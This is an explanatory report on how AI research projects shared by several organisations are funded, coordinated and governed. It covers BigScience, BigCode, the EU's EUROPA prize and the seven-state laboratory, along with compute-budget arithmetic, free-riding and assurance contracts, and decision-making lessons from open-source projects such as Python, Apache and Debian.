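# How AI research projects shared by several organisations are funded, coordinated and directed towards safety

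## What a cross-organisation AI project is

In a cross-organisation AI project, several legally separate organisations jointly build an AI system or carry out one AI research programme. The members may be universities, companies, charities, funding agencies or states. Usually, a single company trains a large AI model privately, then sells access to it or publishes it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with developers from 14 projects, notes that even developers of models that anyone may download usually work alone until the release.

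The word "jointly" is important in the definition because it excludes firms that only download a published model and adapt it. Such a firm depends on someone else's work but shares no budget or decisions with the people who made the model. Linåker and colleagues count this reuse as indirect collaboration, which makes sense for a study of how open models spread. The harder questions about money and authority arise when organisations need one another to create the model.

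### How a large model is made

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text by applying a very long list of numbers, called weights, to the text it receives. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. BLOOM, which an international research workshop published in 2022, has 176 billion weights. Pala (2026) reports in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* that a European Union competition in 2026 asked for more than 400 billion.

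Work starts with data, and many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that needs heavy filtering, or The Pile, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI had already cleaned. Preparing data can be tedious and expensive. BigCode, a collaboration that builds models for writing computer code, wanted to remove passwords, keys and email addresses from its training data but found that existing tools missed too many. According to the project's article on the OECD's AI website, *BigCode*, it paid 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries to label examples, then trained a detector on their labels. It did this before training the model because removing specific information from a trained model is still technically difficult.

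Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing. The model starts with random weights. The computers repeatedly feed it text, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the fragment that follows, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. This continuous computation is called the training run. It produces a base model, which has a broad command of language but is poor at following instructions. Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then on people's judgements of which answers are better, and they usually add filters against harmful output.

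During both stages, developers evaluate the model with standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, and with tests for dangerous or biased behaviour. The last step is the release decision, in which developers choose whether to give out weights, code, access or findings, to whom and on what terms. A developer can withdraw access it has sold but cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

The terms "open-weight" and "open-source" are often confused. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though the developer may keep the data and code private or attach conditions to use. For an open-source model, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for the weights, the code and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open-source licences. Such licences may not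 restrict what people use the work for. Companies often blur the distinction, which critics call "openwashing". OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, promises "truly open" models, by which it means that the data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics will be open. The projects behind BLOOM and BigCode's StarCoder were unusually forthcoming about their data, but they chose licences that forbid certain harmful uses, so on a strict reading neither model is open-source.

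Three inputs are scarce, and the first is chips. Funders and developers measure computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. Training BigCode's StarCoderBase model took 320,256 GPU-hours on 512 chips, or about 26 days of continuous use. The seven states behind a planned European laboratory are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a news report on the launch. That equals roughly 11,400 chips running day and night, or about 300 training runs of StarCoderBase's size. Science|Business' *EIB Group and European Commission join forces to finance AI gigafactories* puts each of the "gigafactories" that the EU wants to build at about 100,000 chips. One of them could supply the laboratory's 100 million GPU-hours in about six weeks.

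These figures are rough, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one in the same hour. Libnanews says the value of the 100 million hours will depend on which machines the states offer and whether researchers can group enough processors for the most demanding experiments. Hours spread across seven countries' computers may suit many small experiments but not one large training run.

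Skilled staff are the second scarce input. A developer at SpeakLeash, the Polish foundation behind the Bielik models, told Linåker and colleagues that an internal team did most of the model training because few other people in Poland had the expertise. EleutherAI published its training software, GPT-NeoX, for anyone to improve, but outsiders rarely contribute because so few know how.

The third is good data. Copyright limits what developers may share, curation takes a lot of time, and organisations that have paid for curation see the resulting data as an advantage over others. The interviewees said that many more groups want to use curated data than want to give it away.

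### Five forms

Cross-organisation projects have taken at least five forms, which differ mainly in who holds the money and the computers.

- The volunteer workshop: BigScience, which the AI company Hugging Face started in 2021 with two French public computing bodies, brought more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries together to build BLOOM, as its organisers Jernite, Ilić and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, recount.
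- The project led by two companies: Hugging Face and the software firm ServiceNow lead BigCode and trained its models on their own computing clusters.
- The grant or prize consortium, a group of organisations that sign an agreement to carry out one project while remaining separate bodies: EUROPA, under the Italian company Domyn, won a competition to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, as the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced.
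- The new non-profit host, a single body that employs the staff and holds the money for a shared programme: ARIA, a British government research funder, set out in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a plan to give £18 million to one such body, and ARIA's programme page now lists that part of the programme as cancelled.
- The laboratory owned by several states: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission in December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), and intend a consortium of states to own a non-profit laboratory.

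Real projects mix these forms. BigScience relied on volunteers, a French public supercomputer and the paid time of Hugging Face employees. The European Future AI Initiative belongs to states, but its founding partners include the chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group.

The five examples also differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. BigScience and BigCode finished their models, so anyone can examine how they worked and what they produced. The Commission picked EUROPA only in June 2026, the two legal bodies of the states' laboratory do not exist yet, and ARIA dropped its plan before any host had started work. Most knowledge about running such a project to completion therefore comes from BigScience and BigCode, which date from the early 2020s and were small by 2026 standards.

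### Why organisations join forces, and why they hesitate

The most obvious reason to join a shared project is cost. The BigScience organisers started from the observation that the rising price of training models had pushed the work into large private laboratories that seldom share the details. States reason similarly. The Polish daily Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describes the seven-state laboratory as a way for Europeans to use common resources instead of building everything separately in each country. Libnanews adds that the founders want it to take on research that is too large for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. However, an openly released model is a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they paid for it, so each possible funder has some reason to wait for others to pay.

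Organisations also collaborate to get data, especially for languages that are poorly represented on the web. AI Singapore, a national research programme, works with Google Research to collect and transcribe recordings of Southeast Asian languages, and encourages regional partners to release their own data. Computing power cannot replace a partner who has the recordings, or native speakers who can judge whether a test question makes sense.

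Some organisers seek legitimacy through broad participation. Jernite and colleagues argued that private development excludes most of the people language models affect and leaves regulators to react to harm after it happens. BigScience therefore brought in lawyers, ethicists and speakers of many languages before the design was settled, and its participants wrote an ethical charter. This is the organisers' case for their own project, and the number of participants does not show how much they changed the model.

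The safety argument for a shared project is that it could ease the fear of falling behind, at least between its members. If two laboratories each fear that caution will make them fall behind, both may cut corners. ARIA wanted its host to exchange safety-critical information with bodies in other countries, partly to avoid "undue incentives to race ahead at the expense of safety". Of the five examples, however, only ARIA's plan made safety the subject of the research. EUROPA's brief is language coverage. Libnanews lists the themes of the states' laboratory as models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. This small sample suggests that organisations pool resources for capability far more readily than for safety.

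Rivalry and secrecy, however, discourage collaboration. Linåker and colleagues found that some developers treat their pre-training methods as corporate secrets and that many keep curated datasets to themselves. Organisations are most reluctant to share where sharing would save the most money. They are more willing to share widely needed tools that none of them sells. For example, the National Library of Norway wanted Hugging Face's code to run on a different software framework, so the two organisations converted it together. Both could use the result, and the parts that fitted only the library's own data stayed out of the shared code.

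The other deterrent is delay. Partners have to agree on their plans early, because one that joins halfway through can disrupt the experiments and the division of resources. But the field changes so fast that groups struggle to keep long commitments. Projects between states also involve extra procedures. Before the seven-country laboratory can begin research, its founders must set up two legal bodies, choose a director and reserve the computing time. They expect to start operations in the second quarter of 2027. A company with its own chips can avoid nearly all of these delays.

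### Two borrowed traditions

People who organise these projects have mostly borrowed their methods from open-source software and from large-scale science.

Programmers with different employers, or none, have maintained shared software for decades. Open-source governance is the set of rules these projects use to accept contributions, settle disputes and choose leaders. Some projects let one person make the final decisions, and others work by consensus. Many give more influence to people who contribute more and better work. Larger projects may move to a neutral foundation. For example, PyTorch, a widely used AI framework that Meta once controlled, moved to the Linux Foundation.

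Open-source methods fit AI imperfectly, because programmers can patch software piece by piece but nobody can do that to a training run. A developer at Ai2, a non-profit research institute, described finding a bug in the way PyTorch shuffled numbers. Once the team reported it, PyTorch's maintainers could correct the code, but a model already trained with the bug would keep its effects. Post-training can change how a model behaves, but nobody can find and replace a faulty line in the weights or remove one member's contribution. Open-source habits therefore work well for datasets, tools and tests, but members have to agree on the training run before it starts. Marin, a newer project, is trying to bring model development closer to open-source software by opening its whole research process to public proposals and code review from the first day.

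Large scientific projects offer a precedent for sharing a machine that no member could afford alone. Jernite and colleagues name the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, among BigScience's inspirations, and say it brought together more than 10,000 scientists and 100 universities and laboratories. But particle physicists face little commercial pressure to get a result first, so they can wait for one another in a way that AI developers often cannot. A consortium that builds a language model competes with companies selling the same kind of product, and some of those companies may be its own members.

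In both traditions, much depends on people who can win agreement from colleagues they do not employ. ARIA, a funder, judged applicants on their ability to build a sound organisation as well as their ability to do the research. CFG, a European think tank, asked for leaders who are "both technically and politically savvy" in its advice on a planned European Frontier AI Initiative. These are expectations, and neither body had results from a finished project of this kind to support them. We need to test the claim behind them, that the success of a cross-organisation AI project depends as much on organisational skill (the ability to assign authority, divide work, recruit, secure funds and hold people to commitments) as on technical skill in research and engineering.

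## What members put in and what they get back

Before a shared project can train a model, its organisers have to persuade others to contribute money, computing time, staff or data. Each type of contribution carries a different risk for the contributor.

If a project collapses, a funder that gave cash loses what it has paid so far. Paying in stages can limit that loss. Computing time usually comes from a public body that already owns the machine, so providing it takes little extra cash, but other scientists have to wait for the same chips. A consortium whose data are not ready when its allocation begins usually cannot carry its unused hours over to the following year.

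Employers who lend staff pay salaries whether or not the model works, and volunteers give up time they could have spent on their own research. Hired workers risk much less. The crowd-workers who labelled passwords and email addresses for *BigCode* had no stake in whether the model succeeded. They earned more than the US federal minimum wage and, after adjusting for local prices, as much as the highest state minimum, then $16.50 an hour.

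Data suppliers can lose even when the project succeeds, because they cannot remove their data, such as a newspaper's archive, from a trained model.

### A compute budget for BLOOM

Organisers can estimate computing time fairly well in advance. They usually start from the rule

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model reads. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the computers work out how to adjust it. The next step converts operations into chip time:

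GPU-hours = C / (3600 × operations per second × utilisation)

Here "operations per second" is the chip's theoretical top speed and utilisation is the fraction of it that the chip achieves in practice.

BLOOM makes a good historical case because its developers published all the figures. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on the model, give 176 billion weights and 366 billion tokens, so

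C ≈ 6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.87 × 10²³ operations.

They trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and their fastest set-up reached 156 trillion, a utilisation of 0.5. That gives

GPU-hours ≈ 3.87 × 10²³ / (3600 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 688,000.

The reported figure is 1,082,990, or 57% more. Working backwards from it, the chips did useful work at about 32% of their top speed.

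Much of the gap probably arises because the BLOOM team saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The 156 trillion figure includes this repeated work, about a quarter of the total, but 6ND excludes it. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 918,000 hours. The remaining 18% would cover slower stretches, restarts and waiting. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, who calculated BLOOM's carbon footprint, timed the run at just over 118 days, which on 384 chips is almost exactly the reported total, so the team seems to have counted all the hours it held the chips, including unproductive ones.

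A consortium that had asked for 688,000 hours of chip time would have run out with more than a third of the training still to do and no hours left for experiments. Luccioni and colleagues found that the final run used about 37% of the electricity that BigScience's computing consumed. Smaller trial models, tests and other work used the rest. If chip time was proportional to electricity use, the whole project needed nearly three times the hours of the final run.

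France paid for BLOOM's computing through a public grant of time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM's developers estimated that the computing, including preliminary experiments, would have cost $2–5 million at commercial cloud prices.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Union has since offered a much larger amount of computing as a prize. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February. The single winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train an openly available model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, and would try to outperform the best existing systems. EuroHPC is the legal body through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers, and it has bought 12 of them (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

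Cineca, the Italian computing centre that hosts one of those machines, listed the entry rules in its notice *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A private company had to lead, though universities could join. The industrial members had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Applicants had two months to apply. They needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all the official EU languages, and they had to promise open weights and an open architecture.

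These rules left much of the early risk with companies. Only a group that had already spent heavily on large models could enter, so the public did not have to pay for a beginner's mistakes. Few European firms are likely to have qualified. Domyn, which did, had earlier released models of 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

The European Commission chose EUROPA, the consortium that Domyn leads, on 19 June, some weeks after the May date originally planned. The other members are two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, IAIS and IIS. As CzechCrunch's *Bude mít Evropa svůj ChatGPT?* reports, they won computing time but no money. Presumably they have to find money for salaries and data elsewhere. If the model disappoints, the public will have lost a year of machine time and the members whatever they spent on staff.

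Domyn is also taking a larger financial risk of its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reported in August that the company had raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, which it must repay whatever happens to EUROPA. The money is for Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy with close to 6,000 Nvidia chips. Colosseum is separate from the EU prize, but winning the contest helps Domyn persuade customers that it can build models worth running there.

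Little news of progress has appeared since June. 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports from 30 October, gives a planned size of about 500 billion parameters and a release in 2027. That date fits the promise by Domyn's founder, Uljan Sharka, to release the model within a year. TecnoAndroid's *EUROPA, IA a guida italiana da quasi 1.000 miliardi di parametri* describes a model already in training, with encouraging early tests and nearly 1 trillion parameters, almost double the October figure. It gives no test scores and cites no other source. The consortium may have enlarged its design, or one of the reports may be wrong.

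Domyn released a small model, Domyn Edge, with 4 billion parameters on 20 October. It was trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, the EuroHPC machine at Cineca. EuroHPC JU's *Domyn Edge* records a public award of 5 million node-hours for the project from July 2025 (a node is a unit containing several chips). Domyn therefore had experience of training on EuroHPC's machines before it won the larger prize.

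By the 6ND rule, training Domyn Edge took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, four-fifths of BLOOM's total, although it has only one forty-fourth as many parameters. A minimum number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of ambition, because a consortium could pass the 400 billion minimum with a model it had barely trained. The requirement to outperform the best systems is a better test, provided that someone independent checks the results.

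The Commission stated the prize as a share of capacity, so its size in GPU-hours is unclear, but the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much computing EUROPA might need. The organisers encouraged a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For such a model, N counts only the weights in use. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses about 50 billion at a time, according to Libero's *Il nuovo asso dell'intelligenza artificiale europea?*. If EUROPA also used 50 billion at a time and were trained on as many tokens as Domyn Edge, it would need 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times BLOOM's total. At BLOOM's efficiency, that is about 11 million A100 hours, or 1,250 of those chips running for a year. Training would take far fewer hours on newer chips, though experiments would add many to the total.

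### One winner or several

The argument for choosing a single winner is that a competitive model needs a minimum amount of computing time. If that minimum is 11 million hours, four teams with under 3 million each will produce four models that nobody uses. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*, a commentary on the award, adds that private investors favour languages with large markets, so a model for all 24 official languages needs public backing. It also points out that the EU has no fallback if EUROPA fails.

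Suppose a team given all the computing hours has a 60% chance of producing a useful model. If four teams split the hours equally, and each has a chance q of success and fails independently, the probability of at least one useful model is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. This exceeds 60% when q is above about 20%. Splitting the hours is therefore better if a team with a quarter of them keeps more than about a third of the original chance. If a quarter is too little to produce a useful model, q is close to zero and giving one team all the hours is better. In practice, the teams' failures would be linked because they would use similar data and methods, which weakens the case for splitting.

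The EU had already tried spreading resources across several teams. In the Large AI Grand Challenge, launched in November 2023, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million computing hours, according to LUMI, one of the supercomputers that hosted them. Each start-up's 2 million hours was nearly twice what BLOOM's final run took. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, reports that the organisers asked for models of at least 30 billion parameters. One winner, now called Dragon LLM, later designed a new architecture. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* says it matches the quality of leading models with a third of the computing power. The Commission is praising a company it funded, but a small team could plausibly find a method that needs less computing power, and everyone else would benefit from it.

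Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a 24-month contest to create up to three European AI laboratories, with as much as €1 billion in later funding for the winners (The Next Web, *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*). SPRIND named the first entrants in July (*TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI*, 2026). A jury reviews the results after each of three stages, so SPRIND can stop funding a weak team before spending most of the money.

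Mistral also weakens the case for concentrating public computing. The company released its trillion-parameter model with open weights and is paying for the series from a €3 billion funding round, so a European firm can build a model this large without a consortium or a public prize. But the model ranked only 32nd of 44 on one general index, and it specialises in finding software flaws, which does little for speakers of Maltese or Latvian.

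The Commission was probably right to give one team most of the hours for the final run, but wrong to choose that team on proposals and past work alone. It could have given three or four consortia enough time to prepare data and train small models, then compared the results. That would have taken several more months and used some of the allocation on duplicated trials, but avoiding dependence on a single untested consortium would have justified the modest delay and duplication.

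### Why members wait for one another

EuroHPC supplied the computers for EUROPA, so the project's members did not have to agree on who would. Other schemes rely on voluntary contributions. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has launched one called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), under which it asks companies and charities to give researchers access to models, computing, data, software or training. The first seven to pledge were the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind.

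Economists describe the difficulty with such gifts using the linear public-goods game. Each of n members starts with an amount w and contributes some part of it, g. The contributions add up to G, which pays for something everyone can use. Each member's payoff is

payoff = w − g + αG

where α is the benefit each member gets from one unit in the common pot. The interesting case is 1/n < α < 1. Because α is below 1, a member who gives one unit gets back less than one. Because α is above 1/n, the group as a whole gets back more than one.

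Take seven members, as in RAISE's first round, with 10 units each and α = 0.4. These numbers are only an illustration. A unit in the pot returns 0.4 to the giver and 2.8 to the group. If each member gives everything or nothing, one member's payoffs are:

| What the other six do | Payoff from giving 10 | Payoff from giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All six give | 28 | 34 |
| Three give | 16 | 22 |
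| None gives | 4 | 10 |

A member is 6 units better off giving nothing, whatever the others do. If all seven reason this way, each ends up with 10 units when each could have had 28. This is called free-riding, and it doesn't require ill will. Even a member who badly wants the project to happen does better when others pay for it.

People give more than this in laboratory versions of the game. John Ledyard found in a 1995 survey of the experiments that players typically begin by giving around half of what they have, then give less as the rounds go on. Donors' costs and benefits also differ. A software licence costs its owner almost nothing to copy, and Nvidia may gain future customers when scientists learn to work on its chips. A member will give without persuasion if its private benefit from giving exceeds the cost.

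RAISE, however, asks donors for sustained support beyond their direct commercial interests, which the game predicts will be scarce. The Commission relies mainly on publicity. It plans to review the scheme each year and have pledges and progress presented at a summit. This may discourage companies from breaking their promises, but they can also avoid embarrassment by promising little.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

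An assurance contract deals with free-riding more directly. Members pay what they pledged only if total pledges reach a threshold. Like ARIA's 20% co-funding rule, this is a form of conditional funding.

Suppose the seven members agree that their pledges of 10 will bind only if all seven sign. If the other six have signed, the last member can no longer get 34 by holding back. It gets 28 if it signs and is left with 10 if it refuses, because refusing cancels the deal. If another member has already refused, signing makes no difference because the deal is off anyway. A member therefore never loses by signing, and gains 18 when everyone else signs.

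An agreement that needs all seven members to sign can easily fail. A budget cut or a change of mind by the board can stop a member from signing. If each member has a 90% chance of being able to sign, and these chances are independent, all seven sign only 48% of the time. A member that knows the others need its signature can also demand special terms.

Lowering the threshold to five raises the chance of success to 97% if everyone who can sign does so, but it brings free-riding back. When exactly five members sign, each of them gets 20 and the two who stay out get 30. Every member would prefer to be one of those two, so they may spend months waiting for others to sign, and if three hold out the project fails. The organisers have to choose between requiring all seven to sign, which lets any one member stop the project, and accepting the risk that some will free-ride.

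Even a unanimous contract can fail if each member expects the others to refuse. A member then has no particular reason to sign, and a small legal bill is enough to deter it. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that if too few members sign, the organiser should pay a bonus to those who did, so that they gain from signing even when the deal fails. However, someone has to risk the money for the bonuses, and a public funder might find it hard to explain why it paid companies for a project that never started.

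Contributions in kind are also much harder to check than cash. Everyone can check whether a member has paid €10 million, but not so easily whether a company has lent its best engineers or the ones it could spare, or whether a dataset is as clean as promised. A useful contract for an AI consortium would need to specify chip types, dates, people and data formats, and what happens if a member delivers late.

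### Credit, ownership and data rights

Organisers can also reduce free-riding, without restricting access to the final model, by giving contributors benefits that others don't get. Anyone will be able to download EUROPA's model, but only the members will have learned how to train it. In Domyn's announcement (2026), Sharka calls the expertise and infrastructure even more important than the model. Members can also test early versions and prepare products before the public release.

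For academics, the main private return is authorship. The BLOOM paper has several hundred authors, grouped by the work they did, and many appear in more than one group. Within most groups the order is alphabetical by first name. This lets a lawyer or a data curator claim credit alongside the engineers, but an appointments committee may struggle to tell what any one person did. A 2015 particle physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors, and physicists have learned to rely on internal records and letters of reference to judge individual contributions. A young AI researcher whose next employer expects first-author papers takes a bigger risk by spending a year on a shared model.

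Companies care more about intellectual property. Research agreements usually separate what each partner brings from what the project creates. In EU-funded research, partners normally own the results they generate themselves and give one another the access needed to do the work. This is manageable for software or a dataset but works badly for model weights, which nobody can divide by contributor, so members need to settle who owns the model before training starts.

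An open licence largely settles what members get back, because it gives everyone the same rights, apart from any ban on harmful uses. The Grand Challenge's organisers required open weights and architecture in advance, so Domyn must earn its return from related services, such as helping banks and governments run models on their own computers. Sharka has said the two main obstacles are investment and persuading European companies to adopt home-grown systems. Domyn still bears the commercial risk after the release that these companies won't adopt them.

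The Human Genome Project, the international public effort to read human DNA, shows how openness can disadvantage the people who produce data. In 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should release assembled stretches of more than 1,000 DNA letters, preferably within 24 hours, and place the whole sequence in the public domain. The rule stopped members from hoarding results or using patents to get ahead of the others. It also let outsiders analyse the data before the producers had published. Celera, a private rival, combined the public sequence with its own and sold access to the result. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, funders and scientists asked users of such data to let the producers publish the first full analysis.

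Releasing gene sequences early had substantial wider benefits. In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and had protected for up to two years, with genes that were public from the start. She found 20–30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes. This supports early release for data that many others can build on. It applies less easily to text and code, whose authors may have good reasons to refuse to share their work.

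BigScience's organisers deliberately did not require open data, because that would have excluded communities willing to support research but unwilling to give up control. Jernite and colleagues describe a plan in which local data hosts would hold material from providers in their own region, under a standard agreement setting out what provider and host owed each other. Researchers would apply for access for a stated purpose, and the host would check that the purpose matched the provider's wishes. The host would also carry out legitimate requests for removal.

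BigScience's data arrangement depended on people continuing to do the work. The project drew on about 250 sources and covered 46 languages, including only those for which enough speakers had volunteered their time. In June 2022, with the year-long workshop nearly over, the organisers were still building the body that would manage the data afterwards. A host needs paid staff to handle removal requests, so a provider's rights would last no longer than the host's funding.

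BigCode faced a harder version of the problem because it gathered publicly posted code, under licences that allowed broad reuse, rather than collecting data from willing partners. It then built a tool called "Am I in the Stack" that let programmers search for their work and ask to have it removed. Programmers had to hear of the project and make the request themselves, and some asked too late because the models were already in training.

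BigCode promised to update the dataset regularly to remove the code of people who had opted out, and the dataset's terms require anyone who downloads it to use the latest permitted version. If BigCode can no longer maintain the dataset, it has promised to stop distributing it in its current form and to narrow the permitted uses, including for training new models. It also built a search tool that shows whether generated code matches something in the training data, so that users can credit the original programmer. BigCode suggests that such tools might one day support revenue sharing. For now, programmers whose code trained StarCoder can use the model for free and can be credited if a user chooses to check for a match.

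## Who has the authority to decide

Once members have agreed on funding, they still have to agree on who makes decisions. *Module 3*, training material from the American biomedical data programme Bridge2AI, distinguishes management from governance. Management is the daily running of a project, while governance covers who has the right to make big decisions and what happens when people disagree. A well-managed project can still stall because nobody knows who has the authority to overrule whom.

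Suppose a consortium is two-thirds of the way through a training run when a newspaper publisher asks it to remove the newspaper's archive from the training data. The consortium could carry on and leave the archive out of its next model. It could drop the archive from the remaining third of the data, which takes almost no effort but leaves the archive's influence in the weights. Or it could start again, which for a run of BLOOM's size would throw away about 720,000 GPU-hours. BigCode faced this problem when some programmers' removal requests came too late, and it removed their code from later versions of the dataset.

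Disputes between members can also waste computing time. If the training run continues during a dispute, the members may have to discard more work later. If they pause it, the chips sit idle, and a 72-hour pause on BLOOM's 384 chips would waste about 28,000 GPU-hours.

Open-source projects have settled such disputes in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who may propose a change | Who may block it | How a deadlock ends |
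|---|---|---|---|
| Single leader | Anyone | The leader | The leader decides |
| Established contributors | Anyone | Any one of them | The objector gives way, or nothing changes |
| Elected or appointed committee | Usually anyone | A majority of the committee | The committee votes, and members can sometimes overrule or replace it |
| Foundation with a member board | Anyone in the project | The project's leaders, or the board on money and legal matters | The board or its delegate decides |

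### A single leader

Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, led it for about 28 years as its "benevolent dictator for life". Anyone could write a Python Enhancement Proposal, and developers debated it in public, but van Rossum or someone he chose decided whether to accept it.

This arrangement broke down over PEP 572, a proposal for a new way to assign values. *Python post-Guido* (Edge, 2018) recounts that the debate filled enormous threads on two mailing lists, where the same objections kept recurring, and that neither of two polls favoured the feature. Van Rossum, by then a co-author of the proposal, accepted it anyway. He resigned in July 2018 without naming a successor. *Transfer of power* (Yury, 2018), a colleague's reply, quotes his message, which said he never again wanted to fight so hard and "find that so many people despise my decisions".

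A single leader could settle the archive dispute in an afternoon, which is an advantage while the chips are running. But the losing side knows whom to blame, and a leader who burns out can leave the project with no agreed way to make decisions.

In open-source software, people who dislike a leader's decisions can copy the code and carry on without the leader. This is called forking, and the threat of it gives a leader or sponsor a reason to listen. In late 2014 several leading developers of Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers, forked the project because they were unhappy with how its corporate sponsor, Joyent, ran it. The two versions merged the following year under a new foundation.

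The threat to leave and continue the project elsewhere is much weaker during a training run, because dissenters can take the code and perhaps the data but not the computing time. BigScience divided its volunteers into working groups, but Linåker and colleagues report that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators and that its chief scientific officer had the final say. Between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full time. When a sponsor employs the project's leader and controls access to the computers, everyone else depends on its goodwill. A BigScience volunteer who lost an argument could have appealed to Hugging Face or left, but could not have trained the model elsewhere.

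### Established contributors and lazy consensus

The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that hosts many open-source projects, gives authority to people who have earned it through their work. Its projects make most decisions by "lazy consensus", in which a developer announces a plan on a public mailing list, usually waits 72 hours, and goes ahead if nobody objects. The foundation chose 72 hours to allow for time zones and volunteers' other commitments. It defines consensus as a decision, or at least a compromise, that everyone can live with, even if they don't agree on every detail.

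Lazy consensus works well for software because most changes are uncontroversial and a developer can undo a bad one. Asking everybody for explicit approval would waste far more time than the occasional mistake.

In Apache Software Foundation projects, any qualified voter can veto a change to the code, but they must give a technical reason, such as a security hole or a loss of performance. Nobody can overrule the veto. The foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* calls for a vote on binding decisions that are hard to reverse. Its *Decision Making* sets out two thresholds. "Consensus approval" needs at least three votes in favour and no veto, while "majority approval" needs at least three votes in favour and more for than against.

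A consortium that copied these rules would have difficulty deciding what to do about the archive. Silence would be weak evidence of agreement, since many members would lack the expertise to judge the proposal and the publisher's staff might not read the mailing list. The veto would also favour the default. One engineer can keep the archive in if removing it counts as the proposed change, but one objector can stop the run if further training on the archive counts as the proposal. The members need to agree on which counts as the proposal before a dispute begins, because afterwards each side will choose the default that suits it.

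Apache requires a technical reason for a veto. An engineer could meet this requirement by saying that removing a publisher's archive would make the model worse. The publisher's objection concerns consent, so a strict reading of the rule would give it no weight. An AI project that adopts this veto rule should also accept legal and ethical reasons.

Rule by contributors can also fail gradually. One Python developer suggested letting the core developers vote on each new feature. Another, Brett Cannon, replied that shifting majorities could leave the language without a coherent design. Companies can also gain influence without breaking any rule by paying employees to do enough work to become established contributors, and volunteers with other jobs find it hard to keep up.

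### Elected leaders and committees

Debian, a free operating system built by more than 1,000 people in over 40 countries, shows how a project can move from informal leadership to elections. O'Mahony and Ferraro's *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* follows the project over 13 years, using 48 interviews and more than 17,000 mailing-list messages.

Debian's founder led it from 1993 without written rules, then handed the job to a trusted colleague. The new leader began calling himself president and started several projects to manage Debian's growth. He also proposed an elected board, partly so that he would not be the only person with real authority. Over the following months, contributors lost faith in him and persuaded him to withdraw from the first election. His successor promised to be less directive and led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified.

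Debian's constitution created an elected leader with a one-year term and few powers. The leader must follow the developers' consensus and has no more say over the code than anyone else. A technical committee settles disputes where developers' responsibilities overlap, but it cannot introduce proposals and needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer. The developers together can override or recall the leader. Some tried and failed to recall one in 2006, but they followed the agreed procedure and the project stayed together. Mateos-Garcia and Steinmueller found in *The institutions of open source software* that the same institutions that helped Debian grow also produced conflicts.

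Under Debian's rules, whoever maintained the dataset would decide about the archive first, and opponents would need three-quarters of the committee or a vote of all the developers to overrule that decision. Debian kept the polls open for three weeks in leadership elections so that occasional volunteers could take part. Pausing BLOOM's run for three weeks would have left GPUs idle for about 194,000 GPU-hours, equal to 18% of the GPU time the run used. A consortium can elect its leaders between runs, but it needs a faster procedure for decisions during a run.

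Debian's voters also changed what they wanted from a leader. Many developers said they preferred one who would leave them alone, but no candidate with a hands-off platform ever won, nor did any who offered mainly to manage the technical work. Organisational matters grew from 37% of the average candidate's platform in 1999 to 73% in 2006. From 2003 to 2006, every winner emphasised motivating volunteers and uniting them around shared goals.

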